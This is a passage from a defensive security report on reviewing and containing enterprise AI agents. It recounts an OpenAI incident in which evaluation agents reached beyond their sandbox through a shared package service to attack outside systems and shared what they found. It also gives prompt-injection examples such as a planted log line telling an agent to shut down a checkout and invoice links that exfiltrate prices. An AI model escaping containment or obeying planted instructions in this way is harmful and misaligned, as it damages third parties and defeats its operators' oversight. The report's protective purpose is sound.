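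This applies to services that look much less dangerous than Artifactory. Suppose the purchasing agent sends invoices to an internal converter that turns them into plain text. If an invoice contains a link to a picture, the converter may fetch the picture from the internet. A misled agent could write a document with a confidential price in the picture's link, and the converter would send the price to a stranger's server when it fetched the picture. The agent's firewall would record only a permitted connection to the converter.

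For each shared service, the architect should find out what it can connect to, whether agents can make it contact an address of their choice, and whether one agent can leave data there for another to read. The company can block a converter's internet access because the converter doesn't need it.

A package service is harder to isolate from the internet because it needs a source of new packages. The company could divide the work between two machines. One downloads packages from the internet and checks them, and agents can't contact it. The other stores approved copies for the agents and has no internet connection. Agents should be able to read from the second machine but never write to it. The drawback is that agents have to wait for a person or an automated check to approve any new package they need.

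OpenAI's immediate response was more drastic. It blocked all outbound access from the affected research workloads at first, and later removed Artifactory from that environment completely. It then announced a redesign, which includes these changes:

- **Network limits.** High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system. The exception is a service that supplies stored internet content for specific work. Workloads should also be unable to change their own network limits.
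- **Stronger sandboxes.** High-risk code must run in virtual machines. One set of network controls applies at the sandbox, and an independent set applies to the whole group of machines.
- **Hardened shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that these workloads can still reach.
- **Fast shutdown.** Responders will be able to halt all evaluations that involve a particular workload, agent or task.

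These changes address the main fault because they cover indirect routes as well as direct ones. The service for stored internet content still needs attention, since OpenAI may also let other research workloads use it to fetch live pages. It would then be a shared service with an internet connection, as Artifactory was. Its safety depends on how well OpenAI separates stored content from live fetching and on the independent firewalls around the service.

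OpenAI has published no test results for the redesign and says parts of it, including the shutdown tool, are still in development. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, but Forlini reports that their review covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, so it does not show whether the redesign works.

### Three complete designs

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to arrange such layers for companies in general.

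Tran and colleagues give each agent a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to send. A central control plane, which agents can't reach, writes and distributes the rules. The sidecar applies the fixed rules and the context-based check, and can then allow the action, remove some of the data, refuse, or ask a person.

Tallam divides the work among five "planes". The reasoning plane makes one decision based on the agent's plan, whom the agent is acting for and what it has done so far in the session. It then sends instructions to the network, identity, endpoint and data planes, which carry out the decision with the company's existing tools. The endpoint plane covers the machine on which the action runs. If any plane that must act first can't do its part, the action does not go ahead.

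Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design has seven layers: identity, permissions, sandboxing, network rules, the tool gateway, protection of data and secrets, and detection with shutdown. Approval rules and spending limits apply across all seven. Some layers deliberately repeat each other's checks. For example, an attacker might plant a line in a log telling an agent to shut down a shop's checkout by reducing its running copies to zero. If the agent tries this, the gateway should refuse the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes itself should refuse it.

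| | Gateway and sidecar | Five planes | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Tran and colleagues, August | Tallam, June | Podala Narasimha, October |
| Who decides | A sidecar beside each agent, using central rules | One reasoning plane | The gateway, with further checks by other layers |
| Built | Nothing | The core that makes decisions and keeps records | Sample configuration files |
| Measured | Nothing | The core, with a simulated agent and simulated planes | Nothing |
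| A major gap | An attacker can mislead the context check | Few agent systems reveal their plans before acting | The gateway and sandbox software may have flaws of their own |

The last two designs differ on where decisions should be made. Tallam argues that separate controls can miss harmful combinations of permitted steps because each has only part of the context, and that a single decision made with the full context could catch them.

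However, if an attacker misleads or takes over the reasoning plane, the other four planes will carry out its instructions. After its incident, OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal instead of relying on one central decision. An architect can combine the two approaches by letting a central component make decisions that depend on context, while the firewall and the finance system enforce fixed limits that the central component can't relax.

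Tran and colleagues' design falls between the two, with central rules but a separate enforcement point, or sidecar, for each agent. They borrow a principle from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks: a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. A sidecar often runs on the same machine as its agent, so a program that escapes its sandbox might be able to attack or bypass the sidecar. A separate firewall should therefore accept traffic only from the sidecar.

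In this design, each agent declares its own role and level of trust at start-up, and the control plane uses these to set its permissions. A compromised agent could claim a higher level of trust, so the company should assign roles in its registry of agents instead.

Only Tallam reports measurements. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, the core always calculated the agent's authority correctly, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the sender had. An average decision took between 5 and 15 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The tests don't show how many real attacks the core would stop, or how long a real data system would take to carry out the core's instructions.

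Connecting the core to a real agent may also be difficult. Tallam wants to check an agent at seven points, starting when it forms a plan, but most current agent systems allow a check only when the agent makes a tool call. The design also relies on reversing some actions that turn out to be wrong, but emails and many payments can't be reversed.

Podala Narasimha relies on his own assessment of which layer stops which threat. He proposes a useful test, switching off the layers that would normally block an attack first to see whether the remaining layer stops it alone.

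One of his own samples shows why that test is necessary. It is a rule that makes Kubernetes refuse to shut down the checkout, but it applies only to accounts in the agents' own area of the system. In the full design, the request comes from a tool server whose account is in a different area. He says elsewhere that the rules should cover both kinds of account. But a company that copied the sample unchanged would probably have a second check that never worked, and nobody would notice as long as the gateway worked.

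Of the three designs, only Podala Narasimha's clearly limits the kind of indirect route that OpenAI's agents found. It places network limits on the tool servers as well as the agents. A package service under the same limits could not contact an arbitrary address, though it could still contact the public package sources on its approved list. A sidecar would detect an agent contacting an approved package service, but might not detect where the service connected next.

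There is better evidence for individual layers, such as the sandbox that Jing tested, than for any complete design.

### Does the OpenAI case apply to an ordinary company?

An ordinary company's agent is much less likely to behave like the ones in the incident. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking tasks. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype trained to be persistent and never intended for release. It also had far more computing time for some tasks than OpenAI's customers can buy.

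Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for other ways to succeed mainly when the intended way did not work.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments with this setup, the agent's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls, on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

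These results suggest the safeguards make a large difference, but the results come from the company that sells the product, and the reviewer was judging an attack that had already happened. They also don't cover an agent that a company builds itself on a rented model, with different instructions and no reviewer.

The rate at which OpenAI's agents misbehaved is therefore a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent would. The weakness in the network is relevant to many more systems. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. He points out that browser designers have long assumed that their sandboxes will eventually fail, and that OpenAI did not plan for such a failure.

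He is right about the design, although the agents' abilities also mattered. The design would have held up against a slower attacker, but these agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of Artifactory knew about, and shared what they learned.

Ordinary companies use the same software, so they can have this problem without running any AI agents. JFrog released a fix for all its customers and told those who run Artifactory on their own machines to install it. The Dutch government's Nationaal Cyber Security Centrum also issued a warning, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Artifactory.

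Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. All of these cases, including OpenAI's, come from developers' own testing, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

An ordinary company is worse off than OpenAI in some respects. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox that was supposed to contain nothing valuable, whereas a purchasing agent starts with permission to use the finance system. A stranger can also give the agent a harmful goal by email, so the model doesn't have to develop one by itself. Most companies have fewer security staff than OpenAI, which still took more than five hours after the last alert to begin stopping its agents.

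A company can deal with this without OpenAI's whole redesign. The purchasing agent can do most of its work without running programs, so the simplest protection is not to let it run them. A fixed program can compare price lists in the common formats, and staff can handle the rest. The agent then doesn't need a package service or an elaborate sandbox, but it still needs limits on outbound connections, a gateway and a way to stop it. A coding agent can't do its job without running programs, so the company should give it a virtual machine and a package service with no route to the internet.

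## How is an agent reviewed before and after it goes into service?

Cutting a package service off from the internet protects a company only if someone checks that the route is gone, both before the coding agent starts work and after any network change. A *design review* examines a system's design against its threat model and security requirements, and ends in a decision. For an agent, the review has to continue through testing and daily operation, because the design doesn't determine what the model will do.

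No single standard prescribes all ten stages below, but each appears in published practice in some form.

| Stage | Input | Question | Who answers | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | A short form with the agent's purpose and owner | Who answers for this agent? | Product owner | Nobody accepts ownership |
| 2. Risk sorting | The data it reads and the actions it can take | How much harm could it do? | Security architect | The company forbids agents of this kind |
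| 3. Design documents | A diagram and lists of tools, accounts and versions | What will run, and what can it reach? | Project team | A permission that nobody can explain |
| 4. Threat model | The design documents | What could go wrong? | Architect and project team | A serious threat with no planned response |
| 5. Choice of controls | The threat model and company rules | What prevents or limits each harm? | Architect | Only the model's judgement prevents a severe loss |
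| 6. Testing | A working copy in a sandbox | Do the controls hold under attack? | Red team | An attack defeats a control that the design depends on |
| 7. Written decision | Everything so far | May this version run, and on what conditions? | Review board | The team can't meet the conditions |
| 8. Acceptance of residual risk | A list of what could still go wrong | Is the benefit worth it? | Accountable executive | The executive won't sign |
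| 9. Staged release | The approved version, with little access | Does it behave in service as it did in tests? | Product owner and operations staff | Results cross a limit set in advance |
| 10. Repeat review | A change, an incident or an expiry date | Does the earlier decision still hold? | Architect | The approval lapses, and the agent's credentials with it |

### Registration and risk sorting

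Registration takes minutes, but the later stages depend on it because nobody can review an agent they don't know about. Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026) report in *How Microsoft Does IT* that Microsoft's general policy for internal agents requires each to have two owners, at least one of them an employee. Microsoft deletes agents that lose their owners or stop complying. Its inventory must show who created or changed each item, when, where and how.

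Microsoft then assesses each agent's data, legal compliance, security, identity, actions and "responsible AI" concerns, such as sensitive uses. There are four possible results:

- **Green:** automatic approval.
- **Yellow:** the agent goes live while the review is still under way.
- **Amber:** it goes live only after review and approval.
- **Red:** it needs a high-risk exception.

The yellow category is reasonable when people can undo whatever the agent does. It's a poor choice for an agent that could leak data, because a reviewer who finds the leak a week later can't get the data back.

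A company as large as Microsoft can't avoid automatic approval. It has more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents, and if a person spent one hour reviewing each, the work would take about 280 people a full year. Microsoft advises companies to save human reviews for their most critical scenarios and assets.

A smaller company could sort four common kinds of agent like this:

| Agent | Worst realistic outcome | Risk | Depth of review |
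|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the staff handbook and changes nothing | An employee acts on a wrong answer | Low | Registration, plus automatic checks that it uses the employee's own permissions and can't contact outside addresses |
| Drafts replies to customers, which an employee sends | An employee sends confidential data without noticing | Moderate | One architect reads the design, and testers run a standard set of hostile emails |
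| Changes customers' addresses in internal records | A thief redirects refund cheques | High | All ten stages, with a full threat model, a red team and an executive's signature |
| Administers servers and staff accounts | The whole company stops working and loses its backups | Very high | All ten stages, plus outside testers, a rehearsed shutdown and a person's approval for every action that is hard to reverse |

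ASD's ACSC and its partners would reject the last two because they want agents to do only low-risk work. A company that goes ahead with either should record it as an exception to the agencies' advice.

An agent's overall risk should be its highest score on any factor, because an average can hide a serious problem. An agent that only reads may score low for the actions it can take, but if it reads medical files it still needs a careful review. US federal agencies categorize their systems in the same way. They rate the harm from losing each of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and use the highest of the three ratings for the whole system.

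An agent labeled "read-only" can still leak data. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in an assistant that only answered questions. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* says that agents that only retrieve information need no review, even if they read external websites as well as internal documents. Microsoft relies instead on the platform's data controls and on limiting each agent to what its creator can access. An agent that reads both private data and strangers' text is low-risk only if the platform also stops its answers from sending data out.

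The reviews an agent needs can also depend on where it is used. Microsoft's agent for employees' IT and HR questions needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent staff, because it could access sensitive personal information.

### What the reviewers read

The design documents for the purchasing agent would include its data-flow diagram, every tool with its permissions, the model's version, the accounts it uses, what it keeps in memory, where its logs go and how to stop it. If the team can't list the permissions, the review should stop there, since the threat model would be based on guesses.

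Reviewers can use questions from Google's published approach at this stage. Díaz and colleagues ask whether the agent can clearly tell a user's instructions from other text, whether users can inspect, approve and revoke its permissions, and whether it acts when the user may not be there to supervise. The purchasing agent would do so if it processed invoices overnight, and its approval rules would then have to work with nobody supervising. Díaz and colleagues call their framework aspirational, so it doesn't show that every Google agent already meets it. In July 2026 Google also published 20 questions for companies that build and deploy agents. *Google sets out 20-question framework for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes them as covering development, deployment, oversight and lifecycle management.

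Microsoft requires its teams to follow a Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices that run from design to operation. It has done so since 2004. Microsoft (2026) added six areas for AI:

- threat modelling;
- observability, which means being able to see what the system is doing;
- protection of the agent's memory;
- agent identity and role-based permissions;
- the release and management of models;
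- shutdown mechanisms.

Microsoft argues that security policy fails when teams tick off requirements mechanically, and that AI systems are too flexible for rigid rules. It prefers guidance that engineers can adapt, with examples and reusable patterns. This makes sense for deciding how long an agent should remember a conversation, but less sense for deciding what it can access. Because a rule such as "The agent's account cannot edit bank details" is rigid, a tester can check it and an executive can rely on it.

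For each threat, the team then chooses a control and records what evidence will show that it works. A reviewer should send the design back if the model's refusal to cooperate with an attacker is the only thing preventing a severe loss.

### What red teaming adds

Reading a design can show that a misled purchasing agent would be able to order goods, but not how often hostile text would mislead the model, because that depends on how the model responds to particular words. It also can't show whether the system matches the design. For example, the agent's account may have read-only access to contracts in the diagram, while an administrator has allowed it to edit them. This is how Jing found the two approval faults that design reviews had missed.

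A red team can also test how staff respond to alerts. At OpenAI, for example, on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. A design document would have shown that the alert existed, but not how staff would respond to it.

It helps to test the model and the controls around it separately. To test a control, the red team can use the agent's credentials to send a forbidden request directly, without involving the model. If the finance system has a fixed rule against the agent changing bank details, it should refuse every attempt, and one successful change is enough to stop the launch.

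Tests of the model need many more attempts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of hostile invoices succeed, reviewers need 299 independent attempts with no successes, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5%. If they divide about 300 attempts equally among five wordings, each wording gets only 60. No successes in 60 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.9% for that wording, and a real attacker would use whichever wording works best.

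ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, with and without other agents present, and at different times. They also suggest generating several responses to the same input and selecting among them to draw out the full range of an agent's behaviour. In a security test, the tester would keep the most harmful response. Testers should also reword their attacks, because the agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's results. The agencies also suggest chaos testing, which involves deliberately breaking parts of the system. For example, a tester could switch off the delivery tracker and see whether the purchasing agent stops or makes up a delivery date.

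A test improves security only if each finding has an owner and a deadline. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper from Google, lists four functions that check whether software continues to run securely: red teaming, vulnerability management, detection and response, and threat intelligence. All four pass their findings to the people who fix the problems.

### The decision and the signature

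The written decision should specify exactly what it covers. For a purchasing agent, that would include the model, the tools, the limits of £500 per payment and 20 payments a day, and an expiry date. It should also list the conditions, such as a daily check of payments, and who will verify that they are met.

The review board can approve the agent, approve it with conditions, return it for changes or refuse it. The accountable executive then decides separately whether to accept the residual risk. To accept it for the purchasing agent, the executive signs a statement that a fraudster could take up to £10,000 in a day and that suppliers might learn some confidential prices. The statement describes the possible harm because a rating of "medium" alone wouldn't tell the executive what they are accepting.

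US federal agencies follow a formal version of this procedure, NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. At the sixth step, a senior official reads the security plan, the assessors' report and a dated plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses. If the official accepts the risk, they issue an *authorisation to operate*. The official may attach conditions or refuse, and can delegate the preparation but not the decision.

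Under this arrangement, a system's right to run depends on a named person accepting the risk. An authorisation can have an end date or continue for as long as the agency's monitoring supports it. It covers a system with a defined boundary, so a team that adds an agent to an already authorised finance system should ask whether the authorisation still applies. The official accepted the risk of software that follows known steps, but the agent may combine the same functions in ways the assessors never examined.

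### Release in stages, and reasons to start again

An approved agent should begin with less access than it will eventually have. The purchasing agent could spend its first month only proposing orders and payments, while staff continue to make them. It could then pay small invoices from two suppliers, and later pay invoices up to its full limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend evaluating an agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its access. They also recommend keeping earlier versions so that staff can return to one that worked.

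A month of good results is only limited evidence that the agent is safe. At 60 invoices a day, the agent would handle 1,200 in 20 working days. If it made no serious errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.25%, or about three errors a month. The trial also wouldn't test the agent's resistance to attacks unless a fraudster tried one. The company should therefore keep the payment cap however well the trial goes.

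Five kinds of change should reopen the review.

| Change | Why the old decision may no longer hold | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Earlier test results describe a different model | The supplier replaces the model | All tests of the model, then a staged release |
| New tool | It creates new sequences of actions | The agent gains a document converter | The threat model, including the tool's own connections |
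| New data source | It may bring in strangers' text | The agent starts reading a shared mailbox | The trust boundaries and data labels |
| New permission | It raises the worst possible loss | The payment limit rises from £500 to £5,000, so the worst daily loss becomes £100,000 | The controls and the executive's signature |
| More autonomy | It removes a person who might have caught mistakes | Staff no longer confirm orders | The controls, tests and staged release |

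Incidents, expiry dates and changes in the company's own rules should also reopen an agent's review. Microsoft expects a new professionally developed agent to meet its policies within 14 days of registration, but finds that agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when new policies, measures or deadlines arrive.

An automatic test run is enough for small edits to an agent, provided the architect has decided in advance what counts as small. If teams need a full review to correct a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, they will start hiding their changes.

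The company shouldn't depend on a busy team to report changes to an agent. The system that starts the agent can compare its model version, tool list and permissions with the approved record, and refuse to start it if they differ. This check works less well for a product that runs on the supplier's computers, because the model may change without visible signs. Running a fixed set of tests every night can reveal some of these changes, but only in behaviour the tests cover.

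### What reviewers can measure against

Reviewers need criteria firmer than their own opinion, but the available documents have quite different purposes. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives broad advice, such as limiting privileges and testing incident plans. It is a good source of review topics, but an auditor can't determine from "limit privileges" how much access is too much.

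OWASP offers more detail in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI systems, level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in live use, and that would be the minimum for the purchasing agent.

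One AISVS requirement is that an agent's credentials change on a defined schedule, which a tester can verify in minutes. A credential that opens the whole finance system can still meet this requirement, so reviewers also have to apply the requirements on access. AISVS deliberately omits methods for assessing risk, so a company can't use it to decide whether the agent is worth having. OWASP later announced a separate Agent Control Standard for agentic systems in September 2026.

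AIUC-1 is a certification standard that, according to Schneider, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed with a consortium of more than 250 security leaders. A company must provide specific evidence for each of about fifty requirements. To show that it prevents unauthorised actions, for example, it must produce the configuration that determines which services the agent may reach. An accredited auditor issues a certificate for one year and retests every quarter.

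The standard also changes every quarter. Schneider found that one requirement in OWASP's mapping to the ten agentic risks, on approving system changes, had already been retired. The mapping also identified eight gaps, where an agent might need a control that the standard doesn't require. A team that removes every control the standard doesn't mention could therefore make its agent less safe. Schneider recommends recording the attack that justifies each control missing from the standard.

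*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the framework is still at an early stage, and that the certificate's value will depend on its structure, governance and acceptance in the market. An audit is better evidence than a vendor's marketing material, but there is no long record yet of how certified agents perform.

The European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223, which the joint guidance lists as a resource. The standard covers AI in general, so a reviewer still needs to ask agent-specific questions about tools and delegated authority.

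The EU AI Act is the only one of these that is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, though "appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement. The systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but this wording seems broad enough to include it.

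These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

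NIST is preparing control overlays for AI systems, and its August 2025 plan includes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents (NIST, 2025). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In early December, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had only one overlay text, an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. Predictive AI covers systems that forecast or classify, such as one that scores payments for fraud. A federal agency that wants to authorise an agent therefore still has to adapt NIST's general catalogue of controls itself.

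| Source | Form | Most useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Government advice | Deciding which topics to cover | Few measurable thresholds |
| AISVS 1.0 | 191 testable requirements | Checking individual controls | Doesn't weigh risk against benefit |
| AIUC-1 | Audited certificate | Comparing suppliers | New, and has known gaps |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European baseline standard | Checking AI systems in general | Not specific to agents |
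| Article 15 | Law | Legal duties for high-risk systems | Doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
| NIST overlays | Planned guidance | Federal authorisations, eventually | No text for agents yet |

### Products whose makers disclose little

A company that buys an agent may never see its instructions, its test results or even the name of its model. The supplier may have good reasons for withholding these, since attackers could use some of this information, but the reviewer can't give credit for a control that nobody has described.

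The simplest approach is to treat every unanswered question as if the answer were bad. If the supplier won't say how it separates customers' data, the reviewer assumes that another customer could see the company's data and decides on that basis what the agent may receive. The reviewer can still examine the product's account, network connections and logs, and test a trial copy with hostile emails.

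Microsoft switches off new outside apps by default. Powers and colleagues say such an app must have a Microsoft 365 certification and pass checks on licensing, procurement and third-party governance. An outside certificate reduces the work for each buyer, but it may not cover the feature the buyer wants. Schneider notes that some AIUC-1 controls are optional, and that a signed Statement of Applicability lists the ones that apply. A buyer should ask for that statement as well as the certificate.

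Products can also change after purchase. A document editor that passed its review as ordinary software may gain an agent in an update, so the contract should let the buyer keep new agent features off until someone has reviewed them.

### Agents that nobody reviewed

An employee can now build an agent in an afternoon, so a two-month review gives them a good reason not to report it. Google Cloud's *Office of the CISO 2025 Year in Review* argues that blocking generative AI is ineffective and that companies should provide a safe, supported way to use it. Google sells such services, but the point about incentives is sound. Reviewing low-risk agents quickly also leaves reviewers more time for dangerous ones.

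Microsoft employees can set up personal development environments without asking. Each environment has one owner and doesn't allow sharing, and Microsoft blocks certain actions in it. Employees have to request shared environments, which receive compliance reviews.

Rules and convenience won't get every agent reviewed, so the company should also make access depend on the review. At Microsoft, employees can't give an app access to company data on their own, and staff check that each app requests only what it needs. Such a policy makes it hard for an unregistered agent to get its own credentials, but the agent may still use an employee's login on a laptop. Powers and colleagues acknowledge "partial blind spots" in Microsoft's monitoring of agents, even though Microsoft makes many of the tools its employees use.

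When a company finds an unregistered agent, it makes more sense to suspend any dangerous access at once and give the owner a short deadline to register the agent than to punish the owner. Punishment will teach other owners to hide their agents better.

Surveys suggest reviews have become more common. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. Roughly a third had no process.

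These figures probably overstate how many agents get a proper review. They are self-reported, and "AI tools" includes chatbots and ordinary software with AI features. They also count organisations that have a review process, not agents that have been reviewed, so a company that reviews ten agents and doesn't know about another ninety still counts towards the 64%.

### One gate or continuous review?

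The traditional review is a gate where the project stops while someone examines it and either passes or rejects it. This gives the architect the most influence when changes are easiest to make, before other systems depend on the agent. It also requires a named person to make the decision.

A single review before launch works badly when the system keeps changing afterwards. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and the company reviews the agent once a year, the agent runs for ten months of the year on models that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft (2026) says new models, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour now outpace traditional reviews. It had already described a move to a "continuous" Security Development Lifecycle in 2024, before most companies had agents. In the agencies' procurement scenario, things went wrong because the company checked permissions only at launch.

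Under continuous review, nobody may ever be required to decide whether an agent should be stopped. A dashboard can show 40 warnings for months while each team assumes that another is dealing with them. By then the business relies on the agent, so switching it off would be more disruptive than delaying its launch would have been. Teams can also use the promise of monitoring as an excuse to launch an agent that would have failed a pre-launch review.

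Automatic checks are probably enough for a low-risk agent, and an approval gate would mostly cause delay. If an agent can move money, change records or administer servers, the company needs both automatic checks and a gate. The gate should control the agent's credentials, which expire unless someone renews the approval. Between reviews, automatic tests can run after every change and withdraw access if a critical test fails. A person should decide whether to restore access, because otherwise a team under pressure can rerun the test until it passes.

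## How well do threat models and design reviews find real flaws, and can AI do the work?

Renewing an agent's approval every year protects a company only if the reviews find the serious flaws. Researchers have measured how well people find such flaws, mostly by studying students and small groups of staff, and have more recently begun to test language models on the same work.

### How many threats people find

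Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen give the most detailed figures in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). They taught STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. Two security experts then compared each team's report with the threats in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system.

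The comparison gives *precision*, the share of reported threats that are correct, and *recall*, the share of all applicable threats that the team reported. One team reported 21 threats, of which the experts accepted 18. The team missed another 44 applicable threats.

- Precision = 18 / (18 + 3) = 86%
- Recall = 18 / (18 + 44) = 29%

Most of the findings in this team's report were sound, but readers could not have told from it that the team had missed more than two-thirds of the applicable threats. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an *F1 score*, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. This team's score was 0.43 out of 1.

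The teams averaged 81% precision and 36% recall. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up, and teams that worked longer did not find more.

The students thought the method was fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a review is complete. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with logins and permissions, with 76% precision and 31% recall.

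These students had no practical experience with STRIDE, and professionals may do better. The experts also measured recall against a catalogue of possible threats rather than flaws in a working system. The 36% therefore does not estimate the share of real vulnerabilities that a professional review would find.

A second review could help a good deal. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most omissions. If each team independently finds 36% of the threats, two teams find 1 − 0.64<sup>2</sup>, or 59%, and three find 74%. The real gain would be smaller, because some threats are harder to spot than others.

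Changing the method seems to help less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference in precision or productivity between two ways of applying STRIDE. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which people found threats more effectively with a visual method than with a textual one, but a repeat found the two equivalent. By contrast, recall ranged from 13% to 96% among Scandariato's ten teams, which all used the same method.

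### Threats found and harm prevented

A longer list of threats is not always a sign of a more thorough review. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team of automotive experts documented 27 threats using STRIDE, and another documented 13 using a variant that concentrates on the most important risks. The researchers accepted 12 of the first team's threats and all 13 of the second's. The STRIDE team's other 15 lacked enough detail to judge, but were not wrong.

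Correctly identified threats also differ in how much they matter. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 50% chance each year of receiving a false delivery date that costs £200, an expected loss of £100. It also has a 5% chance each year of paying £400,000 to a fraudster because it can edit bank details, an expected loss of £20,000. A review that finds only the bank details threat can save £20,000 a year if somebody then removes the permission, while one that finds 20 threats like the false date can save at most £2,000.

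Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, came closer to measuring harm. They taught Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, to 25 of the 67 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, listed what could stop it from working, and planned defences.

The training was a one-hour class and a one-hour individual session, in which participants took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan. Together they proposed 147 measures. They judged that the city already had 36% of these in place and that the rest were new or improved on existing defences. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants said they were using the method's ideas in their daily work.

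The researchers then examined 120 days of records:

- An additional login check stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- Staff installed 1,331 monitoring sensors on computers that nobody had been watching, and the sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts.
- The city invited outside security researchers to test a public web service for 24 hours, and they found three unknown vulnerabilities.

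These results are better evidence than a count of threats, because they show that staff acted on their plans and that the new defences faced real attacks. However, the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 541 attempts would otherwise have succeeded, or whether the city would have installed the sensors anyway. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been keener than their colleagues.

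Much of what they proposed was also standard advice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. They might have come up with many of the same ideas by spending an hour with a good checklist. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the applicable standards but hadn't taken these steps. Threat modelling may therefore help partly by making people stop and look for gaps.

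### Do the methods work for AI systems?

None of those studies involved AI agents. The closest test is by Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI to a small German company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications, nine of which were relevant to this system.

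| Risk | Methods that found it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 of 3 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 of 3 |
| Poisoned data or models | 3 of 3 |
| Excessive use of computing resources | 3 of 3 |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | None |
| Excessive agency | None |
| Leaked developer instructions | None |
| Misinformation | None |

"Excessive agency" means a model has more power to act than it should. This may be the most important entry on the list for an agent that can change records or spend money. An architect who relied on any one of these methods would need another way to check what the agent's accounts allow.

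Seven of the company's developers read a summary of the results and filled in a survey. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks, and one said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. They wanted templates, short training and a link to the tool they use to track work. The study covers only one system, and because the researchers applied the methods themselves, it doesn't show how well the developers would have used them.

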